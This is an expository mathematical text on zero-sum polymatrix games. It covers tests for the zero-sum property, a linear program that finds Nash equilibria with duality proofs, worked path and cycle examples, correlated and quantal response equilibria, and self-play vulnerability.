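Players a, b and c stand in a line, and each shows heads (H) or tails (T). On each of the edges a–b and b–c, the two players play matching pennies for a stake of 1, where a wins by matching b and b wins by matching c. In the modified game, b gets 2 more on a–b and 2 less on b–c whenever b plays T. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

| a \ b | H | T |
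|---|---|---|
| **H** | 1, −1 | −1, 3 |
| **T** | −1, 1 | 1, 1 |

| b \ c | H | T |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **T** | −3, 1 | −1, −1 |

Neither edge is constant-sum. The payoffs on a–b sum to 0 when b plays H and 2 when b plays T, while those on b–c sum to 0 when b plays H and −2 when b plays T. If the edges were separate games, T would never be worse for b than H against a, and H would never be worse than T against c.

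With H as the reference action, the four-cell identity is 0 + 2 = 2 + 0 on a–b and 0 + (−2) = 0 + (−2) on b–c. Players a and c do not affect the edge sums, so their parts are all 0. Player b's parts for T are 2 on a–b and −2 on b–c, which add up to 0. The edge sums at (H, H) are also both 0, so the game is zero-sum.

The transformation subtracts 2 from b's payoffs for playing T on edge a–b and adds 2 to her payoffs for playing T on edge b–c. For example, when a plays H and b plays T, b's payoff on edge a–b falls from 3 to 1. Both edges become matching pennies, and b's total payoff is unchanged in all eight outcomes.

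### When the four-cell identity is not enough

Cai and colleagues warn against a tempting shortcut, which is to check only the four-cell identity, or to apply the transformation and see whether the new edges are constant-sum. Their counterexample has two players and one edge. The original game is on the left and the transformed game on the right:

| Row \ Column | A | B | | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
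| **A** | 0, 0 | −3, 0 | | 0, 0 | −3, 3 |
| **B** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | | −2, 2 | −3, 3 |

The edge sums in the original game are 0 and −3 in row A and 3 and 0 in row B. They satisfy the identity, since 0 + 0 = −3 + 3, but they are not constant. The transformed game is still zero-sum.

The two games also have different equilibria. In the original game, B is better for the row player whatever the column player does, since it earns her 1 instead of 0 against A and 0 instead of −3 against B. The column player's best response to B is A, which earns him 2 instead of 0, so the only equilibrium is row B, column A. In the transformed game, B is always better for the column player, and the row player then gets −3 from either action. Every equilibrium of the transformed game therefore has him playing B, so none is an equilibrium of the original game.

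This is because condition 2 fails. Each player has only one edge, so a player's part cannot cancel on another edge. The row player's part for B is 3, so the transformation takes 3 from her whenever she plays B, which changes her best response to column A from B to A. The column player's part for B is −3, so the transformation gives him 3 whenever he plays B.

Each player's payoffs in strategically equivalent games differ only by terms that she cannot influence. The transformation subtracts terms that depend on a player's own action, so it preserves strategic equivalence only if those terms cancel when summed over her edges.

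### Adding a passive player

If a game satisfies the four-cell identity on every edge but fails condition 2, adding a passive player can make it zero-sum. The game's total payoff is a constant plus one term for each player, gᵢ(r), which is the sum of i's parts over all her edges and depends only on her own action r. The passive player shares an edge with every player whose terms are not all 0. On the edge with i, he receives −gᵢ(r) when i plays r, and i receives nothing. His payoff on any one of these edges is also reduced by the constant. The total is then zero in every outcome, and the game is still polymatrix. The original players' payoffs don't change, so their equilibria stay the same.

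In the counterexample, the constant is 0 and the terms are 3 when the row player plays B and −3 when the column player plays B. The passive player therefore pays out 3 for a row B and collects 3 for a column B:

| Row \ Column | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0, 0 | −3, 0, 3 |
| **B** | 1, 2, −3 | 0, 0, 0 |

All four totals are 0. The row player's parts for B are now 3 on her edge with the column player and −3 on her edge with the passive player, so condition 2 holds for her. The column player's parts have the opposite signs, so the condition holds there too.

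The transformation now preserves the original equilibrium, row B and column A. The edge between the original players is still the zero-sum game on the right of the earlier table, but the row player also receives 3 from the passive player whenever she plays B, and the column player pays the passive player 3 whenever he plays B. With these side payments, B earns the row player −2 + 3 = 1 against A and −3 + 3 = 0 against B, as in the original game.

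Some two-player games, including the gift game, can also be made zero-sum without adding a player. For the gift game, this means subtracting 3 from the column player's payoff whenever the row player plays B, and adding 3 to the row player's payoff whenever the column player plays B. The payoffs become (0, 0) in both cells of row A, (1, −1) in row B, column A, and (3, −3) in row B, column B. The equilibrium is still row B, column A, but the column player's payoff there falls from 2 to −1. Anyone who needs the original payoff has to add the 3 back, a step that adding a passive player avoids.

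The passive player can help only if the four-cell identity holds. Suppose b in the three-player example received the extra 2 on a–b only when a played H and b played T. The edge sums on a–b would then be 0, 2, 0 and 0, and the identity would fail because 0 + 0 is not 2 + 0. To balance the total, the passive player would need a payoff that depends jointly on a's and b's actions, as in the three-player Battle of the Sexes.

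With three or more players, a change that makes the total payoff zero can easily destroy the polymatrix form. In any three-player polymatrix game, subtracting the edge sum of the other two players from each player's payoff makes the total zero in every outcome and gives a strategically equivalent game. But each player's payoff now depends on the joint actions of the other two, so in general the new game is not polymatrix and the fast methods don't apply. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) gives a test for whether any game, polymatrix or not, can be made zero-sum by such a change. For two players the test reduces to the four-cell identity, but the number of equations grows exponentially with the number of players.

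### Payoffs in different units

A game can fail the check just because its players measure their payoffs in different units. If c's payoffs in the example were in cents and the others' were in dollars, the identity would fail on b–c. Dividing all of c's payoffs by 100 fixes this without changing c's best responses.

More generally, suppose that each player has a positive weight and the weighted payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. Multiplying each player's matrices by her weight gives an ordinary zero-sum polymatrix game with the same equilibria. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) does this before applying the transformation, and *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) notes that the polynomial-time test carries over to such games. If the weights are unknown, one linear program can find positive weights or show that there are none, because the four-cell identities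 and the player sums are linear equations in the weights. Each player must have the same weight on all of her edges.

### Measuring how far a game is from the class

The check takes edge matrices as input. If a game comes as a full payoff table instead, a linear program can measure how close it is to a constant-sum polymatrix game. Li and Huang define the distance as the smallest δ such that changing each payoff by at most δ turns the game into one. In the original game with n players, the total payoffs of any two outcomes then differ by at most 2nδ.

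A game can have a constant total and still have a large distance. Three-player Kuhn poker is zero-sum, yet Li and Huang show that its distance is at least 1, where the largest payoff is 4. They also computed the distance for blind Goofspiel, in which three players bid cards for prizes without seeing each other's bids. With three prizes it is 2.5, half of the largest payoff. The linear program has to cover every outcome in the table, so it is practical only for small games.

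Li and Huang also found a card game with distance 0. Three players each receive a different card from one deck and then bet or check once, and every pair settles a separate side pot by comparing their two cards. The cards aren't independent, because no two players can hold the same one, but averaging over the deal still gives each pair an expected payoff that depends only on those two players' strategies.

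## Finding an equilibrium with one linear program

Once a game has passed the check, a single linear program finds an equilibrium of it. The version that Cai and colleagues published in 2016 fits in three lines. Its variables are the players' mixed strategies, stacked in one column x as before, and one number wᵢ for every player i:

```
minimise    w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ
subject to  wᵢ ≥ pᵢ(s, x₋ᵢ)    for every player i and every action s of i
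            each player's probabilities in x are ≥ 0 and add up to 1
```

Here pᵢ(s, x₋ᵢ) is player i's expected payoff from action s when the other players follow x, which is the entry of Rx for player i and action s. The constraints keep wᵢ at or above the payoff of i's best reply. Since the program minimises the sum of the wᵢ, each wᵢ equals that payoff at an optimum.

Cai and colleagues prove that the smallest possible sum is 0 and that the profiles x which reach it are exactly the Nash equilibria. In the triangle game with u, v and w, for instance, the best replies at the equilibrium earn 1, 8 and −9, which add up to 0.

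With two players and one zero-sum edge, the program splits into the two linear programs of the two-player case, because the constraints on w₁ contain only the column player's strategy and those on w₂ only the row player's. Minimising w₁ is the column player's program, and minimising w₂ is the row player's program with the sign reversed. In the small matrix game with value 1/2, the bounds are w₁ = 1/2 and w₂ = −1/2.

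### The objective is the total gain from switching

Take any strategy profile x and ask how much player i could gain by switching while the others stay put:

eᵢ(x) = (largest pᵢ(s, x₋ᵢ) over i's actions s) − pᵢ(x)

*Semidefinite network games* calls this number the player's exploitability. It is never negative, because player i's current payoff is an average of her actions' payoffs and cannot exceed the best of them. A profile x is an equilibrium exactly when eᵢ(x) = 0 for every player, or equivalently, when the exploitabilities sum to 0.

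In a zero-sum game the current payoffs pᵢ(x) sum to zero, so the players' total gain from switching to best replies equals the sum of their best-reply payoffs. That sum is the smallest feasible objective value at x, so the program minimises the total gain.

Most of the theorem follows at once. The total gain cannot be negative, so the optimum is at least 0, and any x with a total of 0 is an equilibrium. It remains to show that some x does reach 0. By Nash's theorem the game has an equilibrium, and the total gain there is 0. That completes the first of the two proofs. (If all payoffs add up to another constant c, the same argument gives an optimum of c.)

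Away from the optimum, the objective also measures how much the players could gain in total if each switched alone to a best reply. Suppose all three players in the triangle toss fair coins. Their best replies would earn 0 for u, 10 for v and −5 for w, a total of 5. The whole 5 is v's possible gain, because v now gets 5 and would get 10 by always showing heads.

Suppose a solver stops early with a profile and bounds that satisfy every constraint, and the bounds add up to 0.003. The total gain is then at most 0.003, and since no gain is negative, no single player can gain more than that. The profile is therefore an approximate equilibrium with a known limit on its error, however the solver found it. For 20 players with three actions each, checking this takes one multiplication of R by x, which involves at most 3,420 payoffs. A limit on each player's gain gives a looser limit on the total.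 If each of 20 players could gain 0.001, the total would be 0.02.

In two-player zero-sum games this total is called the duality gap and is a standard measure of progress. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2025) minimise it directly in *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games*. At each step they solve a linear program, on average much smaller than the one for the whole game, to find the direction in which the gap falls fastest. The gap shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches the desired accuracy. In their experiments, with up to thousands of strategies per player, the method was about as fast as a leading gradient method, and often faster. The method relies on the gap being convex, which keeps it from getting stuck at a point that is only locally best. The total gain in a zero-sum polymatrix game is also convex, since it is a sum of maxima of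 linear functions.

### Where the zero sum and the pairs are needed

In a zero-sum game, the players' current payoffs add up to zero, so they drop out of the total gain. Without the zero-sum property, the total gain at x is the sum of the best-reply payoffs minus xᵀRx, which multiplies the players' probabilities by each other. Strekalovskii and Enkhbat (2014), in *Polymatrix games and optimization problems*, proved that finding equilibria in polymatrix games with three or more players can always be turned into an optimisation problem, but in general that problem is not a linear program. The three-line program still runs on a game that is not zero-sum, but its optimal solutions need not be equilibria.

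The constraints are linear because the payoffs are pairwise. The first proof does not depend on pairwise payoffs, so its result holds for any zero-sum game with finitely many players and actions. The best-reply payoffs sum to at least 0, and the sum is 0 if and only if the strategies form an equilibrium. This is true of the three-player Battle of the Sexes, but in that game the bound on the passive player's payoff contains the product of the spouses' probabilities, so the program is not linear. The theorem therefore does not contradict the PPAD-completeness of finding an equilibrium in three-player zero-sum games.

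### A proof by duality alone

Nash's theorem is a heavy tool for a fact about a linear program, and Cai and colleagues show that linear-programming duality is enough.

To build the dual, give each constraint wᵢ ≥ pᵢ(s, x₋ᵢ) a multiplier of at least 0. Each wᵢ has coefficient 1 in the objective and can take any value, so the multipliers of player i's constraints must add up to 1. The multipliers therefore form a strategy profile z themselves. The dual program is:

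```
maximise    v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ
subject to  vⱼ ≤ Nⱼ(r, z₋ⱼ)    for every player j and every action r of j
            each player's probabilities in z are ≥ 0 and add up to 1
```

Here Nⱼ(r, z₋ⱼ), an entry of Rᵀz, is the total that j's neighbours earn on their edges with her when she plays r. So vⱼ is at most the lowest total to which j can hold her neighbours.

If j plays her part of z instead of the action that is worst for her neighbours, they earn at least vⱼ from her on average. Adding these earnings over all j counts each player's earnings on each edge once, which gives the total payoff of the game, 0. No feasible solution of the dual can therefore have a value above 0.

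Both programs have feasible solutions, because any profile satisfies the constraints if the wᵢ are large enough and the vⱼ small enough. By the duality theorem, their optimal values are equal. One is at least 0 and the other at most 0, so both are 0. Some profile x therefore has a total gain of 0, which makes it an equilibrium. This proves, without using Nash's theorem, that every zero-sum polymatrix game has an equilibrium.

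Cai and colleagues add that an optimal z is also an equilibrium. This follows from the condition on player sums used in the check. If player j's neighbours keep their strategies fixed, her payoff and theirs on her edges add up to some number Kⱼ, whatever she plays. She therefore minimises their payoff on those edges by maximising her own, and the largest allowed vⱼ is Kⱼ minus her best-reply payoff. The Kⱼ add up to 0, because together they count every edge twice and the game's total payoff is 0. So the best dual objective at z is minus the total gain at z, and the dual is the original program with its sign reversed. A solver that returns both solutions has found two equilibria, which may coincide.

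### A path of three players, solved by hand

Cai and colleagues use a small game with players a, b and c in a line. Player a has only one action, H, while b and c can each play H or T. On each of the edges ab and bc, the first player wins 1 from the second if their actions match and loses 1 otherwise. So a wants b to play H, b wants to differ from a and match c, and c wants to differ from b.

Write t for the probability that b plays T and h for the probability that c plays H. Against a, b earns −1 from H and 1 from T. Against c, she earns 2h − 1 from H and 1 − 2h from T. Adding the two edges gives her constraints, and the other players' constraints follow in the same way:

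```
minimise    wₐ + w_b + w_c
subject to  wₐ  ≥ 1 − 2t                  (a plays H)
            w_b ≥ 2h − 2,  w_b ≥ 2 − 2h    (b plays H, b plays T)
            w_c ≥ 2t − 1,  w_c ≥ 1 − 2t    (c plays H, c plays T)
            0 ≤ t ≤ 1,  0 ≤ h ≤ 1
```

Since h is at most 1, 2 − 2h is never negative, so the smallest possible w_b is 2 − 2h. The smallest possible w_c is |2t − 1|. The objective becomes

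(1 − 2t) + |2t − 1| + (2 − 2h).

If t is at least 1/2, the first two terms cancel and leave 2 − 2h. If t is below 1/2, they add up to 2(1 − 2t), which is positive. The objective is therefore 0 exactly when h = 1 and t is between 1/2 and 1. In every equilibrium c plays H, and b plays T with any probability from 1/2 to 1. Some profiles show how the total behaves:

| b plays T with probability | c plays H with probability | wₐ | w_b | w_c | Total gain |
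|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 9/10 | −1 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In equilibrium, c always plays H. If c ever played T, T would be strictly better for b, so b would play it for certain, and c would then want to play H for certain. When c plays H, b earns 0 from either action, because what she wins from one neighbour she loses to the other. But she must play T at least half the time, or c would switch to T. At an optimum each wᵢ is player i's payoff, so the last two rows show that a's and c's payoffs differ from one equilibrium to another.

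### Why a star needs less than a triangle

The path is a star with b at the centre, so the objective above splits into a part for b and a part for c. The terms (1 − 2t) + |2t − 1| depend only on b's strategy, and minimising them is the star program of Daskalakis and Papadimitriou with the sign reversed. The term 2 − 2h depends only on c's strategy.

The same split occurs on every star with zero-sum edges. The central player's strategy appears only in the outer players' bounds, and their strategies appear only in her bounds. So she can choose her strategy without knowing theirs, as in a two-player game.

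On a triangle, each player's strategy appears in the bounds of both others, and each bound depends on two strategies, so no player's problem can be solved separately. Suppose u, v and w in the earlier triangle each solve their own star program anyway. Then u and w toss fair coins and v shows heads. The best replies earn 2 for u, 10 for v and −10 for w, so the total gain is 2. All of it comes from u, who would do better by switching, so these strategies are not an equilibrium. The three-line program avoids this problem because it finds all the strategies at once and measures each player's best reply against what the others actually play.

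### Earlier methods

According to *Semidefinite network games*, Bregman and Fokin derived their exponentially large programs by turning the many-player game into a two-player zero-sum game whose strategies are the points of a polyhedron. Cai and Daskalakis report that the matrices of these programs have low rank despite their size. Bregman and Fokin solved the programs with column generation, which solves a smaller program containing only a few of the columns, adds a missing column that would improve the solution, and repeats until there is none. This method does not guarantee polynomial time. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou believed that a sophisticated use of the ellipsoid method could have provided that guarantee, but their own approach was much simpler.

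Their 2009 reduction replaces the n players with two, each of whom represents all n. A representative names one of the original players and one of that player's actions. If the two representatives name neighbours, they receive the payoffs those neighbours would get on their edge. The difficulty is that a representative would rather name the players whose edges offer the highest payoffs and neglect the rest.

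To prevent this, the representatives also play a generalised rock-paper-scissors with the players' names, for a stake of M. The n names form a circle, and each name beats the next one and loses to the previous one. When n is odd, the only equilibrium of this side game is to name every player with probability 1/n. If n is even, adding a player without edges makes it odd. If M is large enough, the representatives have to stay close to equal probabilities, and their mixtures over each player's actions give an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

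The error is at most 2n³α²/M, where α is the largest payoff on any edge. For the triangle, with n = 3 and α = 10, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.01 only if the stake M is at least 540,000. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou chose a stake so large that the error was smaller than any positive optimum a certain final linear program could have. The optimum therefore had to be 0, and the program's solution was an exact equilibrium.

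Ilan Adler pointed out in April 2009 that the side game is unnecessary. One can instead solve the two-player game as a linear program with added constraints that make each representative give every player the same total probability.

For games whose edges need not be zero-sum, Cai and Daskalakis used a "lawyer game", in which the two representatives are called lawyers and the players their clients. This game is not zero-sum if the edges are not. In the three-player example with side payments, if one lawyer picks a and H and the other picks b and T, they get −1 and 3 respectively. The equilibria of such a game can be hard to find and may be unrelated to those of the original game.

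But the game becomes zero-sum again if both lawyers must give each client a total probability of 1/n. To prove this, Cai and Daskalakis replace one lawyer's strategy with the other's, one client at a time. Each replacement leaves the lawyers' joint payoff unchanged, because the total payoff on a player's edges does not depend on her own action. After n replacements both lawyers play the same strategy, and each gets the original players' total payoff divided by n², which is 0.

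With this restriction, a linear program finds a profile where neither lawyer can gain by switching to another permitted strategy. Multiplying its probabilities by n gives an equilibrium of the original game. This program is the dual program above, up to scaling. Ozan Candogan noticed that it could be written in terms of the original players' payoffs, which led to the three-line program and its short proof. Cai and Daskalakis recorded his version in a remark, but kept the lawyer construction because they thought it might be useful elsewhere.

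### Size, and the shape of the solution set

The program has one variable for each action of each player and one more for each player. With 20 players and three actions each, it has 80 variables, 60 lower bounds on the wᵢ, and 20 equations that make each player's probabilities add up to 1. The numbers of variables and constraints grow only in proportion to the total number of actions, so standard algorithms solve the program in polynomial time.

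If the payoffs are rational, the program has a rational optimal solution whose numbers are not much longer to write down than the payoffs. With rational payoffs, every polymatrix game has a rational equilibrium, even if it is not zero-sum, whereas some three-player games have only irrational ones. The zero-sum property makes a rational equilibrium easy to find. Other equilibria can be irrational, such as one in the path game where b plays T with probability 1/√2.

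The optimal solutions of a linear program form a convex set, so the equilibria do too. If x and x′ are equilibria and every player averages her two strategies, the result is also an equilibrium, which was not true of the Battle of the Sexes. In the path game the equilibria form a line segment whose ends are the last two rows of the table. A second linear program can select among the equilibria. For example, requiring the wᵢ to add up to 0 and maximising one player's wᵢ gives the equilibrium that is best for that player.

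When each player has many actions, it can help not to list them all. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) starts with a few actions for each player, finds an equilibrium of the reduced game, adds each player's best reply to that equilibrium, and repeats. Its experiments include polymatrix games with random 20-by-20 matrices on the edges, and five-player games in which an action is any number between −1 and 1. In the quantum games of *Semidefinite network games*, a player's best-reply payoff is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, so the linear program becomes a semidefinite program. Its optimum is still 0, and its optimal solutions are still the equilibria.

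The program can also handle some uncertainty about the payoffs. In *Finding Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, Guo, Curmei and colleagues (2020) suppose that the true matrix R is one of several known matrices or a mixture of them, each of which makes the game zero-sum. They look for a profile that is an equilibrium whichever matrix is the true one. Their program gives every matrix its own set of bounds wᵢ, all with the same x, and minimises the sum of all the bounds. The minimum sum is the total gain added up over the matrices, so it is 0 exactly when such a profile exists. Often none does. Suppose that in the path game the stake between b and c could be either 1 or 2. With a stake of 1, c must always play H in equilibrium, but with a stake of 2, the only equilibrium has c playing H with probability 3/4. No profile is therefore an equilibrium for both stakes, and the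 smallest possible sum is 1/2.

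## Reading the solution: what an equilibrium does and does not tell each player

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium gives each player the value of the game to her and a strategy that secures at least that amount whatever her opponent does. She doesn't need to know which equilibrium her opponent has in mind. None of these properties is guaranteed in a zero-sum polymatrix game, even if every edge is zero-sum.

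### A player may have no single value

In the path game that the linear program solved, c always plays H in equilibrium, and b plays T with some probability t between 1/2 and 1. The payoffs are 1 − 2t for a and 2t − 1 for c, so across equilibria a's payoff ranges from −1 to 0 and c's from 0 to 1. Player b chooses t, but b's payoff is 0 for every t in this range.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* extends this game to a longer chain. A player who can only play H stands at one end, and a player who can only play T stands at the other. Each player in between wins 1 by matching the next player and 1 by differing from the previous one, and loses 1 whenever she fails. With seven players in between, the equilibria are exactly the profiles in which players 1, 3, 5 and 7 play T, and players 2, 4 and 6 play T with probabilities q₂ ≤ q₄ ≤ q₆. The two end players then lose 1 each,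 and the odd-numbered players receive

2q₂,  2(q₄ − q₂),  2(q₆ − q₄),  2(1 − q₆).

These amounts always add up to 2, but any split is possible. The even-numbered players decide it, and they get 0 in every case.

Cai and Daskalakis remark in a footnote that one can show the values are unique if the game is non-degenerate, or after a small perturbation of the payoffs. The path game is degenerate because b's winnings from a exactly offset her losses to c. Suppose the stake between a and b is s instead of 1. If s is slightly above 1, the only equilibrium has b playing T and c playing H, and a loses s. If s is slightly below 1, the only equilibrium has b tossing a fair coin and c playing H with probability (1 + s)/2, and a gets 0. Player a's value is unique in both cases, but it drops from 0 to −1.001 when s moves from 0.999 to 1.001. So when the payoffs are estimates and the game is nearly degenerate,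 a unique value is not much more informative than a range.

### An equilibrium strategy may guarantee little

A cautious player picks the strategy with the best worst case, called a max-min strategy. In the path game, c's max-min strategy is to play H and T with probability 1/2 each, which guarantees her a payoff of 0. In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium strategies are exactly the max-min strategies. But Cai and colleagues point out that c plays H in every equilibrium of the path game, so her max-min strategy appears in none of them.

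Player c's equilibrium strategy, H, loses 1 if b plays H, and playing H does not lower b's payoff. If b had been playing T for certain, b's switch to H takes 2 from c and gives 2 to a. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent can hurt a player only by gaining himself, and in equilibrium he has nothing to gain by switching. With three players, an opponent who gains nothing can still hurt a player, because the third player can gain what she loses.

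So c should play H if she trusts b to play b's part of the equilibrium, and the coin if she doesn't. When b plays T for certain, the coin earns her 0, whereas H would earn her 1.

If every edge is zero-sum, a player's max-min strategy is the solution of the earlier star program with her at the centre. The worst case on each edge depends only on the neighbour at its other end, so her neighbours can produce her overall worst case without coordinating.

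### Equilibrium strategies may not fit together

In the path game, only b's strategy varies between equilibria, so combining players' strategies from different equilibria always gives another equilibrium. Cai and colleagues show that this property, exchangeability, can also fail, using three games of matching pennies arranged in a cycle. Player a wins 1 from b if their coins match and loses 1 otherwise. Likewise, b wins by matching c, and c wins by matching a. Each player therefore wants to match one neighbour and differ from the other.

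Let α, β and γ be the probabilities with which a, b and c play H. Against b, a earns 2β − 1 from H, and against c she earns 1 − 2γ. Her total from H is 2(β − γ), and her total from T is the negative of that, so her best reply earns 2|β − γ|. By symmetry, the players' best-reply payoffs add up to

2|β − γ| + 2|γ − α| + 2|α − β|.

In a zero-sum game this sum is the total gain from switching, and a profile is an equilibrium exactly when that gain is 0. This requires α = β = γ, so the equilibria are all the profiles in which the three players play H with the same probability.

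Every player's payoff is 0 in all of these equilibria, so each player has a unique value, unlike in the path game. But the equilibrium strategies are not exchangeable. All three playing H is an equilibrium, and so is all three playing T. If a plays T while b and c play H, c gets −2 but could get 2 by switching to T.

The equilibria form the diagonal from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) of a cube with axes α, β and γ. The set is convex, as the linear program requires, but it is not a product set, because it does not contain every combination of the players' individual equilibrium strategies. Each player uses every probability from 0 to 1 in some equilibrium, so a product set would fill the whole cube. Advice to "play an equilibrium strategy" therefore does not help a single player choose, since every strategy is one here. Only the fair coin guarantees her value of 0, whereas always showing H can lose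 her 2.

### Shared signals change nothing

One of the classical properties does survive. Suppose a referee draws an outcome from a distribution z that everyone knows and tells each player her action in it. Before the draw, each player can promise to follow the referee or commit to one fixed action. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by committing, which means that for every player i and every action r,

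Σ z(s) pᵢ(s) ≥ Σ z(s) pᵢ(r, s₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over all outcomes s. A correlated equilibrium passes a stricter test, in which a player may wait for her instruction before deciding whether to disobey it. A Nash equilibrium is the special case of either in which the players' actions are independent.

In many games, a referee helps the players coordinate. In the Battle of the Sexes, a referee can toss a public coin to send both spouses to the opera or both to the football, and each then earns 5/2 on average. Neither can get more than 3/2 by committing to one place instead, so both follow the coin. Without the referee, each spouse has only a marginal strategy, the frequencies with which the referee would have named each action. Here, each spouse would toss a separate fair coin, which is not an equilibrium. Adding a passive third player whose payoff offsets the spouses' payoffs makes the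 game zero-sum without changing this, so marginal strategies need not form an equilibrium in three-player zero-sum games.

In a zero-sum polymatrix game, the marginal strategies of a coarse correlated equilibrium always form a Nash equilibrium. Cai and colleagues prove this with the three-line linear program:

1. Let x̂ be the profile of marginal strategies. A player who commits to action r earns a sum of payoffs from her neighbours. The average on each edge depends only on how often that neighbour plays each action, and not on how the neighbours' actions go together. So r earns her the same against the referee's draws as against x̂, namely pᵢ(r, x̂₋ᵢ).
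2. Let wᵢ be player i's average payoff when everyone follows the referee. The condition above becomes wᵢ ≥ pᵢ(r, x̂₋ᵢ) for every action r, which is the constraint of the linear program.
3. The payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so the wᵢ add up to 0 as well. That is the smallest possible value of the objective, so x̂ is optimal and therefore an equilibrium.

At an optimum, each wᵢ equals player i's equilibrium payoff, so the referee changes nobody's average payoff. In the three-player Battle of the Sexes, the proof fails at step 1 because the passive player's payoff depends on whether the spouses' actions match. In a polymatrix game that is not zero-sum, it fails at step 3.

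In the cyclic game, for example, suppose the referee chooses between HHH and TTT at even odds. Everyone earns 0. A player who commits to either action also earns 0, because her two neighbours always show the same side and she loses to one what she wins from the other. Each player's marginal strategy is a fair coin, and the three together are the midpoint of the line of equilibria.

MacQueen and Wright describe the theorem as saying that every coarse correlated equilibrium factors into independent strategies. This is too strong, because the three coins in the example always agree (HHH or TTT) and so are not independent. Only the marginal strategies have to form an equilibrium, and their proofs use nothing more. They extend the theorem to approximate versions. If no player can gain more than ε by committing, then each wᵢ + ε satisfies the constraints and the objective is nε for n players, so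 no player can gain more than nε by deviating from the marginal strategies. The result matters for repeated play because players who keep their regret low move towards coarse correlated equilibria.

### Agreeing on an equilibrium

Players who want to use an equilibrium need to agree on which one. If one solver computes a profile and everyone sees it, nobody has a reason to deviate. But if each player runs her own solver, they can get different optimal solutions. In the cyclic game, player a could then play T while the others play H.

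The players could agree on a rule, such as the equilibrium that is best for one named player, which a second linear program can find. In the path game, however, a prefers t = 1/2 and c prefers t = 1, so they would argue about the name. The quantal response equilibrium offers a rule that singles nobody out. In such an equilibrium, every player chooses each action r with a probability proportional to

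exp(pᵢ(r, x₋ᵢ) / τ),

where τ > 0 is the temperature. Better actions are more likely, but no action has probability zero. At a high temperature everyone plays almost at random, and at a low one almost everyone plays a best reply. Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, gives an equivalent definition. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player also receives τ times the entropy of her strategy, −Σ xᵢ(r) ln xᵢ(r), which is largest when she plays all actions equally often.

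A zero-sum polymatrix game has exactly one quantal response equilibrium at each temperature, no matter how many Nash equilibria it has. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* established this as part of a result on learning, and it allows each player a different temperature. Ma gives a shorter proof along the following lines. Suppose that x and y are both quantal response equilibria. Taking logarithms shows that τ ln xᵢ(r) equals the payoff of r against x plus a number that is the same for all of i's actions, and likewise for y. Subtract one equation from the other, multiply by xᵢ(r) − yᵢ(r) and add over all players and actions. The constants cancel, which leaves

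τ Σ (xᵢ(r) − yᵢ(r)) (ln xᵢ(r) − ln yᵢ(r)) = (x − y)ᵀR(x − y).

The right side is xᵀRx + yᵀRy − (xᵀRy + yᵀRx). The first two terms are total payoffs, so they are 0. The total payoff at the profile halfway between x and y is also 0, so xᵀRy + yᵀRx = 0 and the whole right side is 0. On the left, every term is positive unless xᵢ(r) = yᵢ(r), because the logarithm is increasing, so x = y.

A quantal response equilibrium is only approximately a Nash equilibrium. At temperature τ, a player with m actions can gain at most τ ln m by switching, because her strategy already maximises her payoff plus τ times its entropy, and entropy lies between 0 and ln m. With three actions and a temperature of 0.01, this bound is about 0.011.

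As the temperature falls towards 0, the quantal response equilibria approach a single Nash equilibrium. If all players have the same temperature, it is the one with the largest total entropy. To see why, compare any Nash equilibrium x with the quantal response equilibrium q. At q, no player wants to switch to her part of x once entropy counts, so

xᵀRq + τ·entropy(x) ≤ τ·entropy(q).

No player gains by switching from x to her part of q either, so qᵀRx ≤ 0. Since xᵀRq = −qᵀRx, the first term above is at least 0, and the entropy of x is at most that of q.

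In the path game, this rule selects t = 1/2, where all three players get 0. The approach is slow for b and fast for c:

| Temperature | b plays T with probability | c plays H with probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.9998 |

In the cyclic game, the rule selects the equilibrium in which all three players toss fair coins. In the seven-player chain, players 2, 4 and 6 toss fair coins too, so players 1 and 7 get 1 each, while players 3 and 5 get nothing. The rule is impartial in form, but it doesn't divide the winnings equally. It also doesn't make an equilibrium strategy safe, since c in the path game still plays H and can lose 1.

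All players have to explore for learning to reach the same result every time. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* simulated learning in the seven-player chain, using the temperature as each player's exploration rate. Without exploration, the odd-numbered players always settled on T, but the even-numbered players reached a different mixture in each of 100 runs. When only players 1, 2 and 3 explored, players 4 and 6 still varied from run to run. When all seven explored, every run reached the same result. The paper proposes slowly lowering the exploration rates to zero, so that the learners follow the quantal response equilibrium towards one Nash equilibrium.

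### What self-play guarantees against strangers

Agreement is impossible if the other players are strangers. A game-playing program that learns by self-play, or playing against copies of itself, is usually in this situation, because after training it faces opponents who have never seen the copies. MacQueen and Wright measure the risk by a player's vulnerability, which is her payoff when everyone plays the learned strategies, minus her payoff when she keeps hers and the others choose the strategies that are worst for her. In the path game, c's vulnerability is 2 in the equilibrium where b always plays T, because her payoff can fall from 1 to −1.

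They illustrate the problem with a game of one defender and two raiders. Each raider attacks either the defender or the other raider. The defender either relaxes, and loses 1 to each raider who attacks her, or defends, and loses nothing. A raider who attacks the defender loses 1 to the other raider if the other attacks him. It is an equilibrium for the raiders to attack each other and the defender to relax. If one raider attacked the defender instead, he would win 1 from her and lose 1 to the other raider. But if both attacked her, she would lose 2 and each of them would gain 1.

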